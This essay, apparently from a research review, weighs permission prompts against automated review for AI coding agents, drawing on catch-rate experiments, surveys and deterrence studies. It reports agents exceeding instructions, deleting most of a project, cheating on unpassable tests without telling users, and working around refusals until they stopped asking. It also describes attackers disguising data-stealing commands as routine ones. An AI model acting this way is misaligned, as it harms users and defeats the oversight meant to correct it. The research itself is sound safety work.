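If too many prompts lead people to turn them off, as vendors argue, then an automated reviewer only has to be better than no review, not as good as ideal human review. Turning off protections can be dangerous. In one of the incident reports, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

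This is a good argument for offering those users something better than bypass mode, but it's less convincing as a reason to change the default for everyone. About 75% of Claude Code sessions and 87% of Kiro sessions didn't start with prompts turned off, so for most sessions the alternative was at least some review. Anthropic's new default also did little for people who had chosen bypass mode as their default, because it left their setting in place. It mostly changed the mode for people who had never chosen a default, including some who were still answering prompts.

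Anthropic has two reasonable replies. Many people who stayed in manual mode had rules that let almost any code run, and auto mode sets those rules aside, so the change may well add review for them. A better default might also stop new users from gradually switching to bypass mode as they gain experience. To test the second reply, Anthropic would need to show that bypass use fell after August, but its post was written before the change. The post quotes one customer, the payroll company Gusto, as saying it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass checks, but gives no bypass figures from before or after. OpenAI's evidence has a similar gap. By late April, most Codex Desktop use inside the company, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), ran under Auto-review, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how much of it had moved from Full Access and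 how much from manual approval.

Vendors could also make the prompts less annoying or more useful, for example by offering narrower allow rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a Codex prompt for replacing a word in a single file outside the project. The user could approve the edit once or choose never to be asked again about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user can. A rule limited to that file would have been enough. Anthropic already identifies overly broad rules when a user enters auto mode, so it could warn about them in manual mode too. However, narrower rules could bring back the interruptions people were trying to escape and lead some to choose bypass mode instead.

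Better prompts can help people catch more problems. The main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw data.

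The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and compared four kinds of prompt. Participants approved 55.0% of the malicious requests when the prompt gave only a short description of the action. The share fell to 43.3% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt organized the same information around the action's overall consequence, but the study was too small to establish that this last drop was real.

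The prompt built around consequences worked better than the simplest version, but participants approved fewer harmless requests with it (85.8%, down from 91.7%) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds, up from 16). Participants also had good reason to be suspicious, since half of the requests they saw were malicious, and 12 decisions may be too few for approval fatigue to set in. With the same prompts, users would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests in a product where such requests are rare.

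Even if the results hold, using such a prompt everywhere might not be worthwhile. Under the earlier cost assumptions, with one harmful request in 10,000, the improved catch rate would prevent about $0.31 more damage per prompt, while the extra 17 seconds would cost $0.47. The longer prompt breaks even when about 1.5 requests in 10,000 are harmful, not counting the extra harmless requests that people refuse. Vendors could reserve it for riskier actions and ask less about everything else.

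Many users seem to want something like this. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over permissions, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission.

A product can also let the agent act first and make the results easy to undo. YoloFS, the filesystem proposed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds back an agent's file changes until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the existing setup and had the same 99% success rate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a related method in its experiments, undoing any command the reviewer blocks and telling the agent why. Undoing can restore a deleted file but can't take back a leaked password, so YoloFS still asks the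 user before an agent opens sensitive files.

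## How often do people stop a harmful request when one appears?

Two tests published in August 2026 measured how often people catch planted harmful requests, and their results were very different. Paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) reported that the average player of a browser game caught about two-thirds. Unlike the testers, the players knew they were looking for threats, and the two groups also differed in pace, stakes and the commands they saw. Neither number can be assumed to match the catch rate of people at work.

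### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands its automated reviewer blocked.

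Anthropic published the total for each side and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, and luck can't explain a split of 800 to 6.

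The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a backup. Together, the two reviewers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. If people and the model made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, but they refused only 6. Commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although this inference is weaker if the experimenters reused a few commands many times. Under the earlier cost assumptions, adding these testers behind the automated reviewer would cost about 28 cents per prompt and prevent about half a cent of damage.

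Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognize.

This decline could come from approval fatigue or from differences between testers, since each tester saw only one planted command. Someone who clicks yes without reading gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random, or how many testers had reached 50 prompts. If only 100 had, a true catch rate from about 2% to 11% would fit the result. That whole range is below 17%, so the decline is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

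The decline accounts for few of the misses, though. If the testers had refused commands at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, a commentary on the study, attributes the result to the limits of sustained attention, which might explain the fall from 17% to 5% but not why the rate was so low to begin with.

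### Would real users do better?

Some testers may have read the command, understood it and approved it anyway, because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. That would be consistent with the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which most practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The vendor recorded testers' clicks but not whether they noticed the danger. Asking them afterwards what the command would have done could have separated those who missed the danger from those who didn't care about it.

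Other features of the experiment probably made the testers' job easier than a real user's. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Many real harmful requests look ordinary without the context, like the database command that points at the live server. The testers also saw a dangerous command in every session, which is probably far more often than most developers do. I would guess that people protecting their own work stop an obviously destructive command more than 13.6% of the time, but not necessarily a subtle one.

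Because each tester faced only one dangerous command, we also can't tell from the result how catch rates vary between people. One tester in seven may have read every prompt, or every tester may have read one prompt in seven. If there is a careful minority, making automated review the default would help them less than everyone else and might even make them less safe. Anthropic would need to plant several commands per person, spread over days, to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

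The testers' skill is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison quotes. Someone who doesn't know what a command does can't judge it, however closely they look. The post doesn't list the planted commands or describe the testers' experience with agents, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment. Anthropic also commissioned the study and sells the reviewer that performed better in it. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to come from a few favorable choices in the analysis, but the choice of commands and testers could have made it considerably larger than it would be in other settings.

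Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment. This is a serious omission in principle, because a reviewer that refuses everything would catch every harmful request. For the automated reviewer, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's earlier false alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic. However, the paper's own test on deliberately ambiguous tasks found that the reviewer missed more than Anthropic had reported.

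The closest substitute for the testers' refusal rate on harmless prompts is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday work. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. But after 50 prompts, a catch rate of 5% would be barely distinguishable from the 3%.

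Published reactions have mostly accepted the result. Willison pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for independent confirmation, but not of the findings about the testers. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* calls the experiment double-blind, but Anthropic said only that the testers didn't know which behavior it was measuring.

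### A game in which a third of the commands are harmful

Alex Wauters's game gives players 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. Some commands are routine, such as running the tests, and others would wipe a disk or send passwords to a stranger. Players know that threats are coming. They lose points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, and mistakes freeze the game for a few seconds.

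By August, people had played more than 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions, or about ten per game. Around 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical game had three or four. Wauters gives a mean accuracy of 66.3% and describes the average player as missing one threat in three. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the disk | 11.7% |
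| Lasting changes to the system | A hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Stealing data or running outside code | Sending data to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Going outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more often than any other threat. The command runs whatever script the project has saved under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent a report to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the full script, but players who approved the command apparently didn't read the script or didn't see its significance. Across three threats of this type, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run outside code.

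Players also blocked many commands they should have allowed. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a normal way to delete old build files, 45% of the time, and a command that frees up a busy network port 43% of the time. The safe command they blocked most often, at 59%, was a change to the company's internal package source. Wauters found that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

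These errors suggest that people judged commands partly by how alarming they looked. `rm -rf` is notorious among programmers, so players caught most of its dangerous uses but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Developers type `npm run` every day, and players approved it even with the malicious script on the screen. An attacker who can choose the wording of a command will prefer one that looks routine.

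Some verdicts depend on facts that players can't learn from the game. Players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays the settings for the user's command line. That file is harmless for many developers, but others keep passwords in it. A real user would know whether theirs contains passwords, so they might decide better than a player.

The game provides weaker evidence about fatigue. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of the game, whether players completed many commands or few. Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game, now describes this as fatigue setting in within 60 seconds. In his later analysis, Wauters allowed that players might have been rushing to finish more commands before time ran out. That seems at least as likely, since ten decisions are far fewer than a day of prompts.

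The players were also not a representative sample. The game drew attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and people who choose to play a game about security are probably more alert to threats than most. But they had only about six seconds per command, and might have caught more with longer to think. Some players also submitted invented scores, including one that claimed 465 commands in a 60-second game.

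### What practitioners say they check

*Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, asked practitioners about their own work. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. The survey also found that 33.6% had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

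When asked about their attention in general, 70.1% of people said they paid close attention to permissions, but a much smaller share said they read the requests carefully. Some may have meant that they watch for particular warning signs. For instance, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

Most respondents described this kind of selective attention. While 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. In addition, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about full administrator rights.

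Selective attention is a sensible way to handle many prompts, but it means a person doesn't have a single catch rate. Suppose a developer stops 80% of the harmful requests that look risky but only 5% of those that look routine. If 8 out of 10 harmful requests look risky, the developer stops 65% of them. If only 2 look risky, the same developer, paying the same attention, stops 20%.

A published catch rate depends on which commands the experimenter chose as well as on the people tested. In everyday use, the rate would depend on what mistakes agents make and how attackers disguise their requests. A user could usually stop an agent that tries to delete the home directory but almost never catch a tampered setup script.

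The tester study weakens the defense of prompts based on selective attention, because testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, the kind that careful users should stop to read. Similarly, most practitioners surveyed say they would never give an agent sensitive data, but players of the game approved 35% of the commands in the category that includes reading cloud passwords. The survey respondents, testers and players were different people, and the testers had no data of their own to protect. Still, what people say they would do about a dangerous request seems to be a poor guide to what they do when one appears in the middle of other work.

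The survey can't establish how often people stop harmful requests, because the researchers relied on practitioners' memories and didn't observe their decisions. They recruited partly through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. Practitioners may also misjudge how well they understand what agents do. In the survey, 73.0% said they understood it fully, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all.

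### Why repeated approval isn't a preference

Salerno and colleagues argue that approving 50 similar requests doesn't show that someone wants the agent to go ahead, because practitioners gave other reasons for saying yes. Some clicked through familiar prompts without looking. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another had three hours to deliver work and had stopped reading anything. Approvals like these show that the user wanted to get on with the task, but not that they had considered the action and would accept it again.

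This matters for products that learn from past approvals which requests to stop asking about. If a tired user approves everything in the afternoon without paying attention, the product could allow those kinds of requests automatically from then on. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as a request for automatic approval in future.

Habitual approvals also aren't good evidence that users found the actions acceptable, although people who dismiss prompts as a waste of time tend to assume they are. Still, an approval given out of habit is usually correct, because most requests are harmless.

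### How repetition wears down attention

When a response weakens with repetition, psychologists call it habituation. It differs from tiredness because a rested person can habituate, and a change in what they see can restore their attention. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

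Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the effect for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. People's attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, users became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions that apps requested. The decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

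If habituation begins by the second exposure, the 17% catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions may already reflect much of its effect. Testers who had used coding agents before could also have had the habit already. Approval fatigue could therefore explain more of the misses than the decline within sessions suggests. Testing this would require people who had never seen such prompts and whose first one was for the dangerous command.

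*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers some evidence from real work, in which people reviewed pull requests written by agents. Reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their experience. Easier work probably doesn't explain the rise, because the pull requests didn't get smaller over the period. Reviewers are also unlikely to have become more lenient in general, because their approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same months.

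The researchers also modeled 343 reviewers separately and found that approval rose with experience for 65% of them. Those reviewers may have learned which tasks suit an agent or how to describe them better, rather than become less careful. Reviewers also set aside time to read a pull request, which is finished work, while a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Habituation could easily be stronger with prompts, but this study can't show that.

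### How rarity makes people miss things

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are looking for them. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

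In later experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) concluded that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they caught fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms. If permission prompts work the same way, a user who almost never sees a harmful request would refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, while still being able to tell them apart about as well.

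Rarity may explain the difference between Wauters's players and Anthropic's testers, because the players saw a threat in every third command and the testers saw only one per session. But two more experiments suggest that many other factors matter too. When Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, harmful requests were even more common than in Wauters's game, yet the 20 volunteers who saw the simplest prompt caught fewer than the players did.

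| | Anthropic's testers | Wauters's players | Hossain and colleagues, simplest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | One per session | About 34% | 50% |
| People's task | Coding, with prompts along the way | Spotting threats | Approving or denying requests |
| Time | Not reported | About 6 seconds per command | Median of 16 seconds per decision |
| Harmful requests refused | 13.6% | About two-thirds | 45.0% |
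| Harmless requests refused | Not reported | Up to 59% for one command | 8.3% |

The volunteers probably caught so few harmful requests because the simplest prompt told them so little, since people given fuller prompts did better. In a fourth experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

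### How much of the gap does rarity explain?

The search for tools allows a rough estimate of how much rarity increases misses. When targets went from appearing half the time to 1% of the time, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, a nearly sixfold increase in the odds of a miss. Applying the same increase in odds to the game's average miss rate of about one in three gives 74%. For obviously destructive commands, where players missed 11.7%, it gives about 43%. The testers missed 86.4%, more than either estimate.

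Rarity could account for most of the gap if Anthropic's commands were as hard to judge as the game's average threat. If they were more like `rm -rf /`, as "clearly dangerous" suggests, rarity leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. Even this estimate probably overstates the effect of rarity, because the game's threats were already less common than one in two, and the testers' dangerous command was probably more common than one prompt in a hundred for anyone with a short session. The calculation also uses an effect found in people searching pictures, and nobody has shown that judging commands works the same way.

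The early part of the tester study is another reason to doubt that rarity explains the whole gap in catch rates. People who have answered only a few prompts can't have learned during the session that dangerous ones are rare. They may have expected this from using agents before, but a catch rate of 17% is about 50 percentage points below the average player's.

The more important difference may be that the players were looking for threats. The people in the search experiments also knew that their job was to find tools, even though tools almost never appeared. Anthropic's testers were writing code and had not been told that judging commands was part of the test. Most users of coding agents are in the same position. A developer might do nearly as well as a player, but only if the prompt makes them stop and consider whether the command is dangerous.

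This would be fairly easy to test with the existing game. If Wauters kept the commands the same but made only one in a hundred harmful, another 409,000 decisions would include about 4,000 threats, enough to measure how much rarity raises the miss rate. Omitting the warning about threats for half the players would show how much the miss rate depends on knowing what to look for.

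## Do prompts prevent harm that approval records cannot show?

The experiments on catch rates all begin with a harmful request already on the screen. In everyday use, prompts may also change how many harmful requests agents make. An agent that needs permission to delete files might find a way to finish without deleting anything, and a user who expects to answer prompts might give the agent a smaller job. Approval records can't confirm or refute this deterrence argument for prompts, because they cover only what agents attempted while prompts were on.

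Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions with prompts on. It attempts 5 harmful ones, the user refuses 1, and the other 4 run. Without prompts, the same agent doing the same work would have attempted 20 harmful actions, and all 20 would have run. The log shows only 1 harmful action stopped, but prompts reduced the number that ran by 16.

The same log could also occur if prompts prevented little harm or even added to it. If the agent would have attempted 5 harmful actions with or without prompts, the prompts prevented 1. If it would have attempted only 3 without them, the prompts led to 1 more harmful action. This could happen if users wrote looser instructions because they relied on prompts to catch mistakes.

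### Does an agent attempt less when it has to ask?

Codex needs approval only for actions outside its sandbox, which favors staying inside. Most actions in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues stayed inside, but nobody knows how many would have gone outside if approval weren't required. Staying inside isn't always safe, since an agent can discard a day's uncommitted work without leaving the project folder.

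A literature search found no experiment that varied only whether an agent's actions needed approval and then counted the actions it attempted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three permission designs but used the same seven overreaching actions in each, so the number of attempts could not differ between designs.

A comparison of products hints that prompts do prevent some harm. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 ordinary tasks that tempt an agent to overreach, such as tidying a folder that holds the only copy of some production passwords. They ran the same three models in four products. In OpenHands, which they class as asking before it continues, agents overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which they class as permissive, the range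 was 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so its agents weren't safer merely because they did less.

However, these products also differ in their instructions and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 5.4% in Codex, although both are in the permissive group, so something other than whether a product asks for permission can evidently change the rate fivefold. Qu and colleagues also counted only actions that agents carried out, not ones they considered and dropped.

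*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents could decide whether to consult a simulated user. Agents exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of the runs where they asked something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. The gap may exist because cautious agents both ask more and overreach less. The simulated user also refused every out-of-scope proposal, so some of the gap may come from refusals rather than deterrence. The researchers want studies with real users before anyone treats asking as the cause.

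### Does it matter who is watching?

Some experiments do change what agents are told about oversight, but they warn of a later review instead of requiring approval in advance. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so that any pass was a cheat. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions made a large difference on the same 60 tasks:

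| What the added sentence told the agent | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The agent still solved the honest versions of the tasks as often as before. This is good evidence that at least one model misbehaves less when it expects a check. It also supports the reply that an automated reviewer can deter as well as a person, since the difference between them, two tasks in 60, could easily be chance. The plain rule worked best, so the notices may have worked partly by clarifying what the user wanted. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence about recording doesn't mention any misconduct.

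Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran five models through 600 attempts at similar tasks and, in half of the attempts, told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change. The effect on cheating was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses. In a later set of 280 attempts, they told agents that the written specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and no agent cheated.

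Telling agents that they are being monitored can make them more likely to break a rule. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents into 420 teams and forbade them to discuss their tasks. Of the agents told that a human auditor read the team chat, 6.3% discussed their tasks there anyway, compared with 3.2% of the others. Most of the messages pointed out the broken test, so the agents may have been trying to report it. Cheating was lower in the monitored teams (58.7% against 64.4%, averaged over the three versions of the experiment), but the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

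Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had responded so strongly to Ghosh's notices, never cheated in either of these experiments, so there was no cheating to deter. Deterrence seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording of the task.

A permission prompt could deter an agent more than a notice would, because the action can't happen until someone answers. But it could also deter less, because an agent that has received forty approvals in a row has little reason to expect a refusal.

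### What happens after a refusal?

Trębacz and colleagues warn that training an agent to complete tasks pressures it to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". Codex often finds a safer way to continue after a denial, as defenders of prompts would hope. But OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent worked around several refusals, and after a while it stopped asking and carried on. The paper suggests letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, an agent told "don't read my passwords file" could still look for the password elsewhere, so a user could instead say "don't do anything that needs my password."

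If agents respond to refusals by taking unwatched routes, prompts move harm to places where nobody sees it. Ghosh tested this by offering the agent a second command line and falsely describing it as unrecorded. The agent did not use it in any of the remaining cases of cheating, but there were only four.

### Do prompts change what users do?

A user who expects permission prompts may describe the task more narrowly, and narrower instructions seem to reduce overreach. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, overreach rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, on 76 selected tasks in Claude Code. In the larger set of 500 tasks, where the researchers also varied several other features, the effect was about 3 points for the two models they reported. Nobody has measured whether permission prompts lead people to write such statements.

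Prompts might also help users notice that the work has gone wrong. Suppose someone asks for a fix to a date format, and the agent asks to install a new calendar library. Installing it is harmless, but the request shows that the agent has misunderstood the task. If the user refuses and explains the task again, the log records a false alarm because the request was harmless, even if the refusal prevented a much worse mistake later.

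Agents often don't volunteer that they have cheated. In Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times without mentioning it to the user while they worked. A prompt to approve the edit would have displayed the offending code, though the user would still have had to read it. Asking the agents afterward is easier. When Ghosh requested a final report, they admitted all 55 cheats, including three by a smaller model.

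Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that some of this oversight can continue without prompts. Experienced users approve everything automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

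Experienced users may oversee agents better, but the figures don't show that. A new user who wants to change the agent's direction can do it at the next prompt, while someone without prompts has to interrupt. The interruption rate could therefore rise with experience even if new and experienced users step in equally often.

Interruptions also work only if someone is watching and there is time to act. The median turn (one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent stopping) lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early January, and few people will watch a turn that long from start to finish. Interruptions are a better substitute for prompts when an agent drifts gradually than when it runs a single destructive command, because a user may well notice an agent spending ten minutes on the wrong file but can't interrupt a deletion that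 finishes in a fraction of a second.

Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Of its stops, 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These questions keep the user involved even without permission prompts, as long as the agent recognizes when it is unsure.

### Do prompts put off attackers?

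An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or software package needs the user to approve the resulting request. This rules out at least the commands that look alarming at a glance. The search found no study that measured whether attackers change their plans because of prompts.

Prompts probably deter attackers only modestly, for two reasons. First, malicious actions are easy to disguise. In Wauters's game, almost two-thirds of players approved a malicious script with a routine name. Second, an attacker usually writes one set of instructions for many victims. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, as Claude Code's did in June, the attack can be worthwhile even if users refuse it in all the others. A careful user's prompts may therefore protect that user without discouraging the attacker at all.

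### How much deterrence would prompts need?

If prompts deter agents from attempting harmful actions, they prevent harm that bypass mode would allow. To match an automated reviewer, however, that deterrence has to make up for a large difference in catch rates. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer let through 11.0%. If agents attempted 100 harmful actions under the automated reviewer, 11 would run. With users like those testers, prompts would have to cut attempts by 87%, to about 13, to do equally well.

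| Share of harmful requests the user refuses | Cut in attempts needed to match the automated reviewer |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 87% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 45% |

In the opening example, prompts cut harmful attempts by 75%, from 20 to 5, and the user refused one of those 5, leaving 4 harmful actions. The log shows only the one refusal, but prompts prevented 16 harmful actions. The automated reviewer would face all 20 attempts and let about 2 through. Prompts could therefore prevent 16 times as much harm as the log shows and still prevent less than the reviewer would.

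This calculation assumes that the automated reviewer deters nothing. If it deters agents as well as a person does, as Ghosh's results tentatively suggest, prompts lose that advantage. Prompts might still help through their effects on users, since a silent reviewer gives people no reason to narrow a task or notice a misunderstanding. The reviewer's 89% catch rate was measured on clearly dangerous commands. If it misses a larger share of subtle ones, prompts need to deter less to match it.

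### A randomized test

Testing the effect on agents would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same agent identical copies of the same tasks in a disposable sandbox and randomly vary what it is told:

- its actions run without approval;
- a person must approve certain actions;
- an automated reviewer must approve those same actions;
- its actions run without approval, but a written rule forbids overreach.

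In the second and third groups, the experimenters would approve every request immediately. No real damage could follow, and because nothing would be refused, any difference in attempts would come from the agent's expectations. Another group, with a reviewer who refuses harmful requests, would show whether agents give up or find another route after a refusal. Judges who don't know which group a run came from would count harmful attempts among all the agent's actions, including those that needed no approval.

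A trial needs more actions to detect a smaller effect. If removing approval raises harmful attempts from 5 to 20 per 10,000 actions, about 10,000 actions per group should usually be enough to detect the rise. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7 would take roughly 235,000 per group. Both figures assume that actions are independent. A real trial would need more because one confused agent can make several bad attempts in a row. The model fees needn't be prohibitive. Ghosh's whole project cost $318, and Ozer and colleagues ran their 420 teams for $51.

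Effects on users would take longer to measure. The trial should assign each developer to manual approval or automated review for several weeks, because habits carry over from one session to the next. It should record how developers word their tasks, when they interrupt the agent, and what the agent attempts. The analysis should count each developer in their assigned group even if they switched modes, since otherwise the most impatient people would end up in the same group.

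Anthropic could have run much of this trial in August by first making auto mode the default for a random half of eligible accounts. It introduced the default by subscription plan instead, and customers on different plans probably do different work.

Testing how prompts affect attackers would require a separate experiment. Researchers could pay security testers for each successful attack on a practice system and tell a random half that a person will see every request. If the testers who were told this mostly switch to harmless-looking commands and succeed as often as the others, prompts change the form of attacks without preventing them.

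## What happened with earlier warnings that users almost always accepted?

As with permission prompts, people mostly click past some older safety checks. Microsoft reported in 2008 that Windows users approved about nine in ten requests for administrator rights, and in many hospitals doctors override about nine in ten warnings about the drugs they prescribe. Security researchers expected browser users to treat warnings about dangerous websites the same way, until a large study found that most people heeded most of them. In all three fields, people concluded from high click-through rates that users weren't paying attention, but inattention turned out to be only part of the explanation.

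### Windows users approved nine requests in ten

Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asked for the user's approval before any change that needed administrator rights, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. In *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's blog about building Windows 7, Ben Fathi reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi worried that users were "responding out of habit due to the large number of prompts". Eighteen years later, Anthropic drew nearly the same inference from its 97% figure.

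Fathi also had evidence that didn't depend on the approval rate. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a UAC prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. A careful user might well approve 90% of prompts, but should be able to say what they were for.

The prompts were partly to blame. Fathi conceded that they were hard to decipher. When Microsoft tested new designs that showed where a file came from and whether its publisher was verified, 83% of participants could explain them. Better wording probably couldn't have helped that much if people had simply stopped reading. However, participants in a lab hadn't just sat through weeks of prompts, and Fathi doesn't say whether those who understood the new designs refused more harmful changes.

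The approval rate was little help in judging whether fewer prompts made people more careful. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% in Vista's first months to 33% after the update, while the approval rate rose by two percentage points. Users may have been as inattentive as before, or the programs that still triggered prompts may have been more trustworthy.

Although users approved nearly all UAC prompts, the prompts led software companies to reduce the rights their programs used. Fathi reports that the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, by August 2008, as companies rewrote software that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. A later Microsoft article, also titled *User Account Control*, describes UAC's main goal as getting more people to work with limited rights, even though the prompt "looks and smells like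 a security feature".

Because Microsoft controlled the UAC prompts in Windows, a software company that wanted to spare its customers those prompts had to make its program need fewer rights. Approval records can't show this kind of prevention. The effect may not carry over to agents, because a company that makes both the agent and its permission system can simply ask for permission less often.

### Asking less left a gap

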